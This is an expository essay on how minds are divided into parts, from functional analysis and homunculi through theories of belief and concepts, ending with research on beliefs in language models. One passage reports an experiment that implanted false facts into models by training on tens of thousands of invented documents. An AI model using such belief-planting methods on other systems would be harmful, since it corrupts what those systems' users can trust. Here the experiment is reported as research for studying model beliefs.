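# The parts of a mind: beliefs, concepts, features, modules, heuristics, drives, goals and optimisers

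## What does it mean to divide a mind into parts?

Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists usually explain a mind by naming its parts and describing how they work together, but they disagree about what the parts are. Candidates include beliefs, concepts, perceptual systems, rules of thumb, drives, goals and smaller agents. These are so different in kind that one field's list of parts can look unrelated to another's.

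A woman in a café sees that it is raining and that her bus is coming, and she runs for it. A philosopher would probably explain the run by her mental states: she believes that the bus is about to stop, and she wants to get home dry. Believing and wanting are propositional attitudes, meaning that they relate a thinker to a proposition, such as *the bus is about to stop*. The belief seems to have pieces of its own, such as the concept BUS (philosophers write concepts in capitals), a reusable unit of thought that she also uses when she wonders whether buses run on Sundays. A vision scientist would look for components, parts that do something, such as a subsystem that separates a large moving shape from the wet street behind it. A psychologist of decision-making might credit her with a heuristic, a simple procedure that ignores part of the available information: run if the bus is in sight, otherwise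 walk. An economist might need none of these parts, and could instead use her choices over many mornings to work out a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that places getting home dry and late above getting home wet and early.

All of these descriptions could be true of the same run. The belief lasts a few minutes, while the visual subsystem is still there when she sleeps. The concept is part of the belief, and her components carry out the heuristic. The utility function may not be inside her at all, since it would summarise what she would choose equally well if nothing in her head stored the numbers. The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen intends his term "element" to cover all of these, but whether any one word can usefully cover such a mixed collection is a separate question.

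Most of the proposals rely on the idea of representation. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can do so rightly or wrongly. If the woman sees a shape in the rain as a bus and it turns out to be a lorry, her visual state misrepresented it. Tree rings correlate with a tree's age, but a missing ring isn't a mistake, so most philosophers would not count the rings as representations in this sense. The content of a representation is what it stands for, which in the woman's case is that a bus is coming. Two people can have beliefs with the same content even if their brains differ in every detail.

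The belief belongs to the woman, whereas the signal that marks the edge of the bus belongs to some part of her. Philosophers call these the personal and subpersonal levels. In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Robert Rupert lists the usual marks of personal states: they are conscious, open to introspection, and states of whole organisms or persons. He argues that there is no separate personal level, because the best models of intelligent behaviour mix personal and subpersonal states freely, and sorting those states into levels adds nothing to the models. He does not deny that one can draw the distinction. If he is right, a belief and an edge signal can appear in the same list of causes.

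### Functional analysis

The standard account of how dividing a system into parts helps explain it comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975). The paper is about capacities, the things a system can do. Sometimes a general law explains a capacity directly. For example, a cork rises in water because Archimedes' principle implies a net upward force on it. For more complicated capacities, Cummins describes a different strategy, which is to divide the capacity into simpler ones that add up to it when exercised in the right order. An assembly line can make a product because each worker can do one task and the tasks are organised in a certain sequence. Cummins calls that organisation the program.

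Multiplying 27 by 32 on paper makes a small worked case.

1. State the capacity. Given any two two-digit numbers, the person can write down their product.
2. Divide it. Multiply 2 by 7 to get 14, write the 4 and carry the 1. Multiply 2 by 2 and add the 1 to get 5, which makes 54. Now take the 3: 3 times 7 is 21, so write 1 and carry 2; 3 times 2 is 6, and the carried 2 makes 8. That gives 81, shifted one place to the left, or 810. Add the columns to reach 864.
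3. Explain the simpler capacities in turn. They are recalling the products of single digits, adding small numbers, and writing digits in the right column. Each needs either a further division or a physical explanation.

*Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, argues that the division must end in functions that a physical mechanism performs and that causal laws explain. Until it does, the analysis describes the capacity without explaining it.

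Cummins holds that an analysis is more interesting the less sophisticated the parts are than the whole, the more they differ from it in type, and the more complex their organisation is. His example of a poor analysis is that the circulatory system makes a throbbing sound of variable tempo because the heart beats at variable tempo. This is true, but the heart does almost exactly what the whole system does, and the organisation contributes almost nothing. The multiplication case does well on sophistication but only moderately on difference in type, since some of the parts are themselves multiplications. Cummins concedes that there is no sharp line between good analyses and pointless ones.

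On his account, a part has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity. The heart functions as a pump when we explain how blood carries oxygen, but it could function as a noise-maker when we explain some psychological response to the heartbeat. So functional analyses of catching buses and of keeping one's balance may divide the same brain differently without either being wrong.

Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, distinguishes functional analysis from metaphysical functionalism, the theory that a mental state such as pain is whatever state has a certain pattern of causes and effects. Functional analysis is the more modest doctrine, since one can explain how people multiply by dividing the task into parts without taking a view on what pain is.

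### What exactly gets divided?

The multiplication example can mislead, as Cummins himself pointed out in a later book. The whole person recalls that 2 times 7 is 14, and nothing in the analysis implies that the brain contains one device for single-digit products and another for carrying. The psychologist Anthony Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, therefore divides the strategy into three kinds of analysis. Capacity analysis divides a task of the whole system into subtasks of the whole system, as a recipe does for baking a cake. Functional analysis, in Atkinson's narrower sense, describes what the system's components do and in what order, but leaves open what they consist of. Structural analysis divides the system into physical pieces.

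Atkinson's example of the middle kind is speech shadowing, the ability to repeat words immediately on hearing them. Psychologists have proposed three routes from hearing a word to saying it. On one route, the system extracts individual speech sounds from the sound wave, registers familiar words, converts the heard form of each word into its spoken form, and breaks that form up into sounds to utter. Parts of the speaker perform these steps, without the speaker following them as one follows a recipe. The proposal does not cover where in the brain the steps happen.

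Locating a function involves the further claim that some component from the functional analysis matches some piece from the structural one. The match need not be one to one, because a single component may depend on widely scattered tissue and a single structure may do several jobs, as the tongue does in eating, tasting and talking. The long dispute over faculties and modules is about how far such matching has succeeded in the brain. Atkinson also warns against assuming a separate component for every capacity. People can recognise espresso machines, coffee cups and cakes, but there is abundant evidence that they do not have a separate perceptual system for each.

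David Marr proposed a related scheme in his 1982 book *Vision*, in which a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, for example the product of two numbers. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the numbers and what procedure it uses to get from input to output, such as long multiplication with Arabic numerals or repeated addition. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as neurons or transistors. Some explanations that seem to compete in the bus example belong to different levels. A utility function most naturally describes what the woman's choices achieve, and a heuristic describes how she reaches them, so evidence for the heuristic need not count against the utility function.

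### The homunculus regress

Dividing a mind into parts doesn't explain an ability if one of the parts needs that same ability. Suppose someone says that we see because the eyes send a picture to the brain and something in the brain looks at it. That inner viewer is a homunculus, a little man, and his seeing needs explaining as much as ours did. If he sees by means of another viewer inside him, the series never ends. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference on systems theory, compares this to a recipe for cake that lists cake among the ingredients. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar objection to explaining intelligent action by inner mental rules, and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner complained that a psychologist who appeals to an inner mental event still has to explain that event.

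The usual reply accepts the little men, or homunculi, but makes each less intelligent than the whole person. The psychologist Fred Attneave argued in 1961 that a regress arises "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything" (quoted in Nizami, 2017, *Reductionism ad absurdum*). If some of the work happens outside the homunculus, he has less to do than the whole mind does. Daniel Dennett added in 1975 that the most basic parts must not perform tasks that require intelligence, and that an analysis has "discharged" the homunculi when it reaches such parts. William Lycan later described the parts as a team whose members are each more specialised and less talented than the person they make up. Marvin Minsky's "agents" are a similar idea.

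Colour vision shows how the reply can work in practice. In the 1860s Hermann von Helmholtz explained colour perception by proposing three kinds of nerve fibre with overlapping sensitivities. According to *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, he admitted that he had no anatomical basis for them, and the theory won acceptance because it predicted the results of colour mixing and accounted for colour blindness. Twentieth-century researchers then found three corresponding light detectors in the retina. None of these detectors sees colour as a person does, and scientists can now explain how each responds to light without positing a little man inside it.

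Nizami thinks the reply fails. He argues that if each homunculus contains a smaller one that controls part of the larger one's work, every controller in the nest ends up with the same amount to do. He adds that neurons do not sit inside other neurons. These objections count against Attneave's picture of concentric homunculi, but they have less force against Lycan's team, whose members divide the work without containing one another. It is harder to dismiss Nizami's broader complaint that Attneave and Dennett try to get intentionality, the "aboutness" of mental states, out of parts that have none. Saying that the parts are simple does not explain how their activity comes to have content, so a defender of the reply needs a separate theory of that.

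The philosopher Carrie Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, argues that the parts of a mind never needed to be stupider than the whole. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of the atoms that compose them. A vibrating piano string contains vibrating molecules. Nobody calls these explanations circular, and Figdor sees no reason to treat psychology differently. She says rotation isn't mysterious because people have some everyday acquaintance with it and physicists have equations that determine, independently of anyone's intuitions, what counts as rotating. She argues that psychology now has such equations too.

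Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for decisions between two options, such as whether a blurry image shows a house or a face. In the model, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, then responds. People told to hurry make more mistakes, and the model captures this trade-off between speed and accuracy. Researchers have since applied it to fruit flies, in a study of a genetic flaw that also affects humans. They had to test whether the model would fit flies.

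The fruit fly example shows only that the model extends to unlikely creatures, because a fruit fly is a whole animal. Figdor's case about parts rests more on temporal-difference learning, a model in which a system learns by comparing its predictions with what happens next. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto suggested in 1981 that it might describe groups of neurons as well as animals, and in 2001 Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used it to simulate patterns of neural activity. Figdor grants that shared equations do not guarantee that "predict" means the same thing for a group of neurons as it does for a dog that hears its food coming.

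Figdor also grants that an explanation remains incomplete until someone says how the entities at each level realise the capacity. This keeps the sound part of the original worry, which is that a part's working might be explainable only by citing another part that does the same thing. Long multiplication has multiplications among its parts, but this is harmless because a child can recall single-digit products from a table. So Figdor gives good reason to drop the rule that every part must be less mental than the whole, but an explanation still has to supply a mechanism.

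### When does a system have parts at all?

An analyst can divide almost anything on paper. Herbert Simon, who worked on organisations, economics and human problem solving, gave a test that depends on the system itself. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them, which are weak but not negligible.

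He illustrates this with a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within each room will have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the whole building will be almost uniform. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and responds only to their overall temperature in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough. In a table of the rates of heat flow between all pairs of cubicles, with each room's cubicles listed together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is zero or small.

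On this test, being a part is a matter of degree, because someone has to decide how small the interactions between parts must be. A part also need not be compact. Simon remarks that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, so a scattered network could count as a part. The test is harder to apply to something that interacts strongly with almost everything else. In an economy, most industries have strong links to only a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so Simon has to treat it specially. A memory or attention system that exchanged information with everything else in a mind would raise the same difficulty.

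Simon uses a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why such systems should be common. Their watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He therefore completes 111 small assemblies (100 + 10 + 1) per watch, and an interruption ruins only the one he is working on. Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part.

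Let E(n) be the average number of additions, including interrupted ones, that it takes to finish an assembly of n parts. The watchmaker must first reach n − 1 parts and then try one more, and one time in a hundred that try fails and he starts again. Hence E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + 0.01 × E(n), which works out at

E(n) = (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01.

For Tempus, E(1,000) is about 2,316,000 additions. For Hora, E(10) is about 10.57, so 111 assemblies take about 1,174 additions. Tempus therefore needs nearly 2,000 times as long. Simon's own figure is about 4,000. He multiplies three ratios: Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to complete, Tempus loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption, and Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. Without rounding, his formula gives about 3,775, which is still nearly twice the correct ratio. The formula assumes that each of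 Hora's attempts uses five parts, but nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten. Simon's point still holds after this correction. Without telephone interruptions, Tempus would be slightly faster, needing 1,000 additions to Hora's 1,110.

Simon applies the story to evolution. Complex forms arise far sooner if there are stable intermediate forms, so the complex things that exist will tend to have parts within parts. He warns against taking the number seriously because the assumptions behind it are unrealistic, though he expects that they understate the advantage. The argument gives some reason to look for semi-independent components in an evolved brain. It has little bearing on beliefs or concepts, because nobody supposes that evolution assembled those one by one.

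Simon also leaves open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because they fail to understand whatever is not. Philosophers ask a related question, whether a category such as memory is a natural kind, meaning a grouping whose members share enough that what we learn about some holds for the others. Gold is the standard example, because a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample knows it for the rest. Jade is a looser grouping, since the name covers two minerals with different compositions. If memory is like gold, a discovery about how people remember faces should tell us something about how they remember skills, but memory may be more like jade. A component can have a real function in one person's brain without belonging to a natural kind, so evidence that one mind has a certain part is not enough to show that other minds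 have parts of the same sort.

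## Are beliefs, desires and intentions parts of a mind?

People explain one another's behaviour mostly by beliefs and desires, but it is not obvious that these are parts of a mind. The subsystem that visually recognises a bus is a component, whereas believing that the bus is coming is a state of a person. Some states are separable items, like a file on a disk, which one can delete without changing the other files. Others are properties of a whole thing, like the fragility of a glass. Philosophers disagree about which kind of state a belief more closely resembles, and a few think that there are no beliefs.

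Every propositional attitude combines an attitude with a content, and the two can vary separately. The woman running for her bus can believe that it will stop, hope that it will, or suppose that it will while she works out when she would get home. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) explains why both matter for understanding AI systems. If the concepts KILL and HUMANS are active in a system, it may be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even if we knew which, we still wouldn't know whether the system takes the proposition to be true or aims to make it true. Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are currently active, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France.

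Functionalists tell the attitudes apart by their roles, meaning their typical causes and effects. Perception and inference produce beliefs, and beliefs steer action toward what the person wants. Neither a belief nor a desire predicts action on its own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), Gene believes that it is going to rain but takes no umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain. The definitions therefore look circular, since belief and desire are each defined partly in terms of the other. In 1972, David Lewis solved this by defining them together. His method takes all of a psychological theory's claims about perceptions, beliefs, desires and behaviour, and replaces each mental term with a variable. A person has those mental states if they have internal states that together fill all the roles.

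Beliefs and desires also differ in how they should fit the world, which philosophers call their direction of fit. In 1957 Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on both lists but the man buys margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote. A belief is like the detective's list, which ought to change to fit the world, and a desire is like the shopper's. In Michael Smith's later causal version, seeing that it isn't raining tends to end the belief that it is raining, but a farmer who wants rain goes on wanting it. Anyone who treats belief and desire as a single kind of state has to account for this difference.

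### Why intention might be a third state

Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions are distinct from beliefs and desires. Many philosophers had thought that an intention was just a strong desire, perhaps with a belief that one will act on it. Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister on Saturday and also wants to stay at home. She can rationally want both, but she cannot rationally intend both. Her desire to go competes with her other desires, but once she intends to go, the matter is settled unless something reopens it, and she starts to look up trains and turn down invitations. If two trains are equally good, she can intend to take one without wanting it more than the other.

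A defender of the older view could say that the consistency comes from the belief, since nobody can rationally believe that she will be in two places at once. Bratman replied that people can intend to do things without believing that they will do them. An absent-minded man may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while doubting that he will remember. This is a good case that planning needs a state with its own role, but it does not show that the brain stores intentions separately. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and intentions as informational, motivational and deliberative states. Software engineers have built "BDI" agents that explicitly represent all three, but these programs show only that a mind could work that way.

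### Sentences in the head

Jerry Fodor defended the view that comes closest to treating a belief as a file stored in the mind. To believe that the bus is coming is to have an internal symbol that means *the bus is coming* and plays the role of a belief. The symbols belong to a language of thought, an inner code with a grammar, which need not resemble English. His best-known argument, made with Zenon Pylyshyn, is that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. This is what one would expect if both thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different order. The theory also explains how reasoning can be a physical process. A machine can get from *A or B* and *not A* to *B* by responding to the form of the symbols, without anything inside it understanding them.

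Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, revived the hypothesis by listing six properties that such a code tends to have:

- It has discrete constituents. One can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest, whereas in a picture of a pink square the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
- Roles are independent of what fills them, so JOHN is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved.
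- Predicates apply to arguments to make something true or false, as in "Mary is tall".
- It has logical operators such as NOT and OR.
- Its representations are available for inference automatically, without help from spoken language.
- Its symbols can be abstract, standing for a bottle without specifying any shape or colour.

They claim that the six properties tend to occur together, though a code need not have all of them. They say this cluster appears in research on object perception, infants, animals and adults' automatic judgements, where spoken language can explain little. They also accept that minds use images, maps and other formats. So their case, if it succeeds, shows that some mental representations have sentence-like structure, but Fodor's view of belief needs more than that. Nearly everyone believes that wild zebras don't wear overcoats (Dennett's example), yet hardly anyone had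 stored a sentence saying so. Fodor's defenders reply that people derive such beliefs from stored ones when the question comes up. If they are right, many of the things we ordinarily call beliefs are not stored.

### Dispositions

Dispositionalists can easily explain the zebra example. They hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways, and people had those dispositions before anyone asked about zebras. In Robert Stalnaker's version, someone who believes that P is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. Eric Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to think and to feel, such as a disposition to be surprised on learning that P is false.

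Schwitzgebel's best argument comes from people who fit the pattern only partly. Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but her snap judgements of her students consistently favour some races over others. On the file view, either she has the belief stored or she doesn't. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know how she argues, judges and feels, there is no further fact about whether she believes it. But if beliefs are dispositions, they explain less. A glass breaks because of how its molecules bond, and to call it fragile is only to say that it has some such structure. Likewise, we can know Juliet's dispositions without knowing which parts of her mind produce her behaviour.

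### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett treats belief as a pattern of behaviour. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises his three ways of predicting a system. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the system will work as designed, which is how most people deal with a computer. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this last strategy predicts well is a believer.

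Dennett gives the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, but its code contained no line to that effect. Dennett still thinks belief is more than an observer's interpretation. He says that Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would miss real patterns if they never thought in terms of beliefs.

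The same pattern of behaviour can have very different causes. Chris Leong, commenting on jbkjr's essay, describes a metal ball that seems to pursue goals because someone is moving it with a magnet. The intentional stance may predict the ball's movements well, even though the goals are not the ball's own. Rohin Shah adds in the same discussion that the stance's success so far gives no reason to expect success in new circumstances. That expectation requires some knowledge of the mechanism behind the behaviour.

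### Eliminativism, and a network that stored 16 propositions

Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that there are no beliefs or desires. He regards everyday psychology as a theory, and thinks it is a poor one because it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, and does not connect with neuroscience. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, then found a better theory and concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Churchland expects scientists to reach the same conclusion about beliefs. Critics object that he must believe his own conclusion, but this assumes that asserting something requires a belief, which is part of what he disputes. A stronger objection is that everyday psychology predicts ordinary behaviour very well, and that the things a theory describes can exist even if the theory is incomplete.

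Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that common sense assumes "propositional modularity": beliefs and desires have content, cause behaviour and other attitudes, and are functionally discrete. Discreteness means that a person can lose a single belief, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. It also means that one belief can affect what a person infers or does while another has no effect. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he slept at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service. He could infer that the butler is lying from either belief or from both, and common sense assumes that there is a fact of the matter about which beliefs he used.

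They then trained a small neural network, Network A, to judge whether sentences were true, using ten true sentences and six false ones. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight inputs coded the subject and eight the predicate, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly judged two sentences it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

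No separate part of Network A corresponds to the belief that dogs have fur. The network has 73 adjustable numbers: 64 connection strengths from the inputs to the hidden units, four from the hidden units to the output, and five biases, which shift how readily a unit responds. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight inputs, so it uses 32 of the 64 input connections, along with the other nine numbers. Half of those 32 are also used for every other sentence about dogs, and the rest are also used for "Cats have fur". It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the information that dogs have fur was active or idle when the network answered a question about paws.

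Ramsey and his co-authors trained Network B on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its numbers differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of it amounted to the extra belief. They add that networks of this kind that store the fact that dogs have fur need not have any feature in common that a connectionist could name, whereas psychologists treat people who believe it as a natural kind. Network B is a slightly awkward example because the code for "eggs" switches on two inputs that no other sentence uses. Cutting those inputs' eight connections would leave the other 16 answers unchanged and might well spoil the seventeenth. This is an accident of the coding, and nothing similar holds for "Dogs have fur".

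Critics objected that the network was a toy, and that it needed retraining to learn one new fact, whereas Henry needs only to hear where the keys are. Ramsey and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs. Other critics tried to identify beliefs inside the network, for example with the pattern of activity across the four hidden units when the network receives "Dogs have fur". But that pattern vanishes with the next input, whereas people keep beliefs for years. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but the same connections underlie all these dispositions, so one cannot be active while another is inactive. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code might store each proposition separately, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument.

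The most effective reply is that common sense may not assume that beliefs are discrete. Stalnaker or Dennett could accept everything about Network A and still call it a crude model of a believer, because neither says how beliefs are stored. The argument does threaten Fodor's view, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks that one particular belief must have caused Clouseau's inference. Even then, we could conclude that common sense is wrong about beliefs, rather than that beliefs do not exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that his planets did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates such cases from those like phlogiston, where scientists concluded that the thing itself did not exist, and that the choice is a judgement call.

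### Fragmented belief

A belief system could also have parts much larger than single beliefs. In 1982 David Lewis reported that he used to think Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. The three beliefs could not all be true. Lewis explained that he had more than one body of belief, each consistent, and that different situations called up different ones. Philosophers call this fragmentation. It explains how someone can hold contradictory beliefs without inferring every proposition from them, and why a person may fail to put together two things she knows.

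Fragmentation is easy to invoke after the fact, since one could posit a new store of beliefs for every lapse. A man who knows his keys are in the refrigerator but keeps searching the bedroom may simply have failed to remember where they are. Fragmentation is a more definite claim if it means that the beliefs in a fragment become available together, so that a cue which brings back one tends to bring back the others.

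### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

There is no accepted theory of belief for AI systems, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, so the answer depends on the theory. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the main theories to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. Their main example is a set of agents from 2023 that lived in a simulated town. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there.

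Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires on Stalnaker's kind of dispositionalism and on Dennett's view, because the agents behave as believers would. They conclude the same on Fodor's view, because the agents' records contain meaningful sentences that affect the agents' behaviour. On Schwitzgebel's view, an agent without conscious experience would be a borderline case. A theory that ties belief to the workings of human psychology might exclude the agents. The conclusion about Fodor's view seems too quick. A diary also contains meaningful sentences that influence its owner, and the agent's records do nothing until a language model reads them. A follower of Fodor would want to know what happens inside that model. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether these models process representations or only memorise and look things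 up.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested something close to Dennett's criterion. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields, including screening patients for kidney disease and spotting the culprit in the party game Werewolf. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, some of them probability judgements and others decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16. For each yes-or-no decision *j*,

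logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The formula requires a "yes" to become more likely as *z* rises. Without some such restriction, one number could encode any behaviour whatever.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from the probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weak models. Allowing two hidden numbers brought no detectable improvement. The researchers also posed the same choice in different words. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking when the chance of winning is above a third, and a test is worth doing when the chance of illness is above a third if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as a false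 alarm. Weaker models changed their threshold when the wording changed, but the strongest mostly did not.

So belief is a good predictor of what capable models do, at least for yes-or-no questions of this sort. Their beliefs still need not be separate parts, since a system could pass the test while storing its information as Network A does. It is also unclear whose beliefs they are. When two of the models reasoned in writing before giving a probability, about half the variation in their judgements on a given case depended on which reasoning they had produced. Some of the belief therefore seems to belong to the particular conversation.

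Other researchers look inside the models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. Chalmers discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Their probe could detect from the network's activity whether a given square held a black tile. When they altered the activity to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network uses the information.

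Probes for truth in general have been less reliable. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer of a model, but up to the tenth layer they rated false negated statements as true and true ones as false. The same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers. The early probes had presumably learned something that correlates with truth in plain sentences, such as which words belong together. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that true-or-false probes often confidently misclassify statements that are neither, and that a probe with a third category generalises better.

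Attempts to edit single beliefs provide evidence about the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded might exist. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers altered one middle layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised flying to Rome to see it, but did not mention the Eiffel Tower when prompted about a tower in Rome. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts, for example that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Targeted edits often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged. Training on 40,000 invented documents worked much better. The new belief usually showed up in recipes and in estimates of what bakeries spend on maintenance, and it persisted when a second model argued against it. These results fit distributed storage better than separate storage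 of each belief, although the targeted edits may have failed because the method is crude.

The same training produced something like Lewis's street map. A model that had been taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Whether the model believes in the inverse cube law has no simple answer, for much the same reason as with Juliet.

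The evidence on desires is thinner. Smolin and Wilder wrote the payoffs into most of their decision prompts, so the models did not need desires of their own to make a choice. Chalmers points out that training a probe requires an independent record of the right answers. Researchers have such a record for whether a tile is black but not for what a model wants, so probes are hard to extend to goals.

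## Are concepts or features the smallest units of thought?

Philosophers and psychologists mostly agree that people build their beliefs from reusable concepts such as BUS, but they disagree about whether concepts have parts. BUS might consist of simpler concepts such as LARGE and VEHICLE, or it might have no internal structure. Researchers who study neural networks have similarly not agreed on which features a network encodes, even though they can measure and alter everything inside it, which nobody can do with a brain.

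### What is a concept made of?

According to the oldest theory, a concept is a definition. BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, and anything that meets both conditions is a bachelor. People can form concepts like this. In experiments that Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin published in 1956, volunteers saw cards that varied in properties such as colour and shape, and worked out which cards belonged to a category by testing one possible rule after another. Most everyday concepts have less clear boundaries. When Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people in 1978 whether a stroke is a disease, the answers varied and many people changed theirs a month later, which would be odd if they were applying a definition.

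Prototype theory replaces the definition with a summary of the properties that members of a category tend to have, none of which is essential. In 1975 Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the attributes of things such as chairs and telephones. People rated the items that shared the most attributes with the rest of their category as its best examples, so a chair was a better example of furniture than a telephone. But people rate some examples as better than others even when everyone knows the definition. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447. Ratings of typicality are therefore weak evidence about what a concept consists of.

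A third possibility is that people store individual examples, or exemplars, and classify a new thing by its similarity to them. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer (1978) devised a case in which this theory and prototype theory make opposite predictions. They used shapes that varied in four ways, with two values each, so each shape can be written as four digits. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The prototype of A is 1111, because 1 is the more common value in every position. The shape 1110 is one step from that prototype and 1010 is two steps away, so prototype theory implies that 1110 should be easier to learn. However, 1010 has two neighbours one step away in A and none in B, whereas 1110 has one in A and two in B. People made fewer mistakes with 1010, as exemplar theory predicts. John Paul Minda and David Smith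 later objected that people may memorise the shapes because there are only nine, and that prototype models do better when categories are larger.

According to the theory account, a concept is more like a small theory, with beliefs about why things have the properties they do. In 1989, Lance Rips asked people about a round object with a diameter halfway between those of a pizza and an American quarter. They thought it was more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that quarters come in only one size. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994 and found this result only when people had to reason aloud. So people may use their theories to classify things only when they stop to think, and otherwise rely on similarity.

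Jerry Fodor, whose language of thought treats beliefs as inner sentences, held that all four accounts confuse a concept with what people know about the things it stands for. On his view, called conceptual atomism, DOG is a symbol without parts. It means *dog* because of a reliable causal connection with dogs, and someone could have it without believing that dogs bark. His main argument is that concepts have to combine. Anyone who has PET and FISH can think PET FISH, and its meaning depends on the meanings of the two parts. But a typical pet is a cat or a dog, a typical fish is something like a trout, and a typical pet fish is a goldfish, so the prototype of the combination does not come from the prototypes of its parts. Prototype theorists can plausibly answer that people also draw on their memories of goldfish, but then something other than the prototypes has to explain how people understand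 combinations they have never met.

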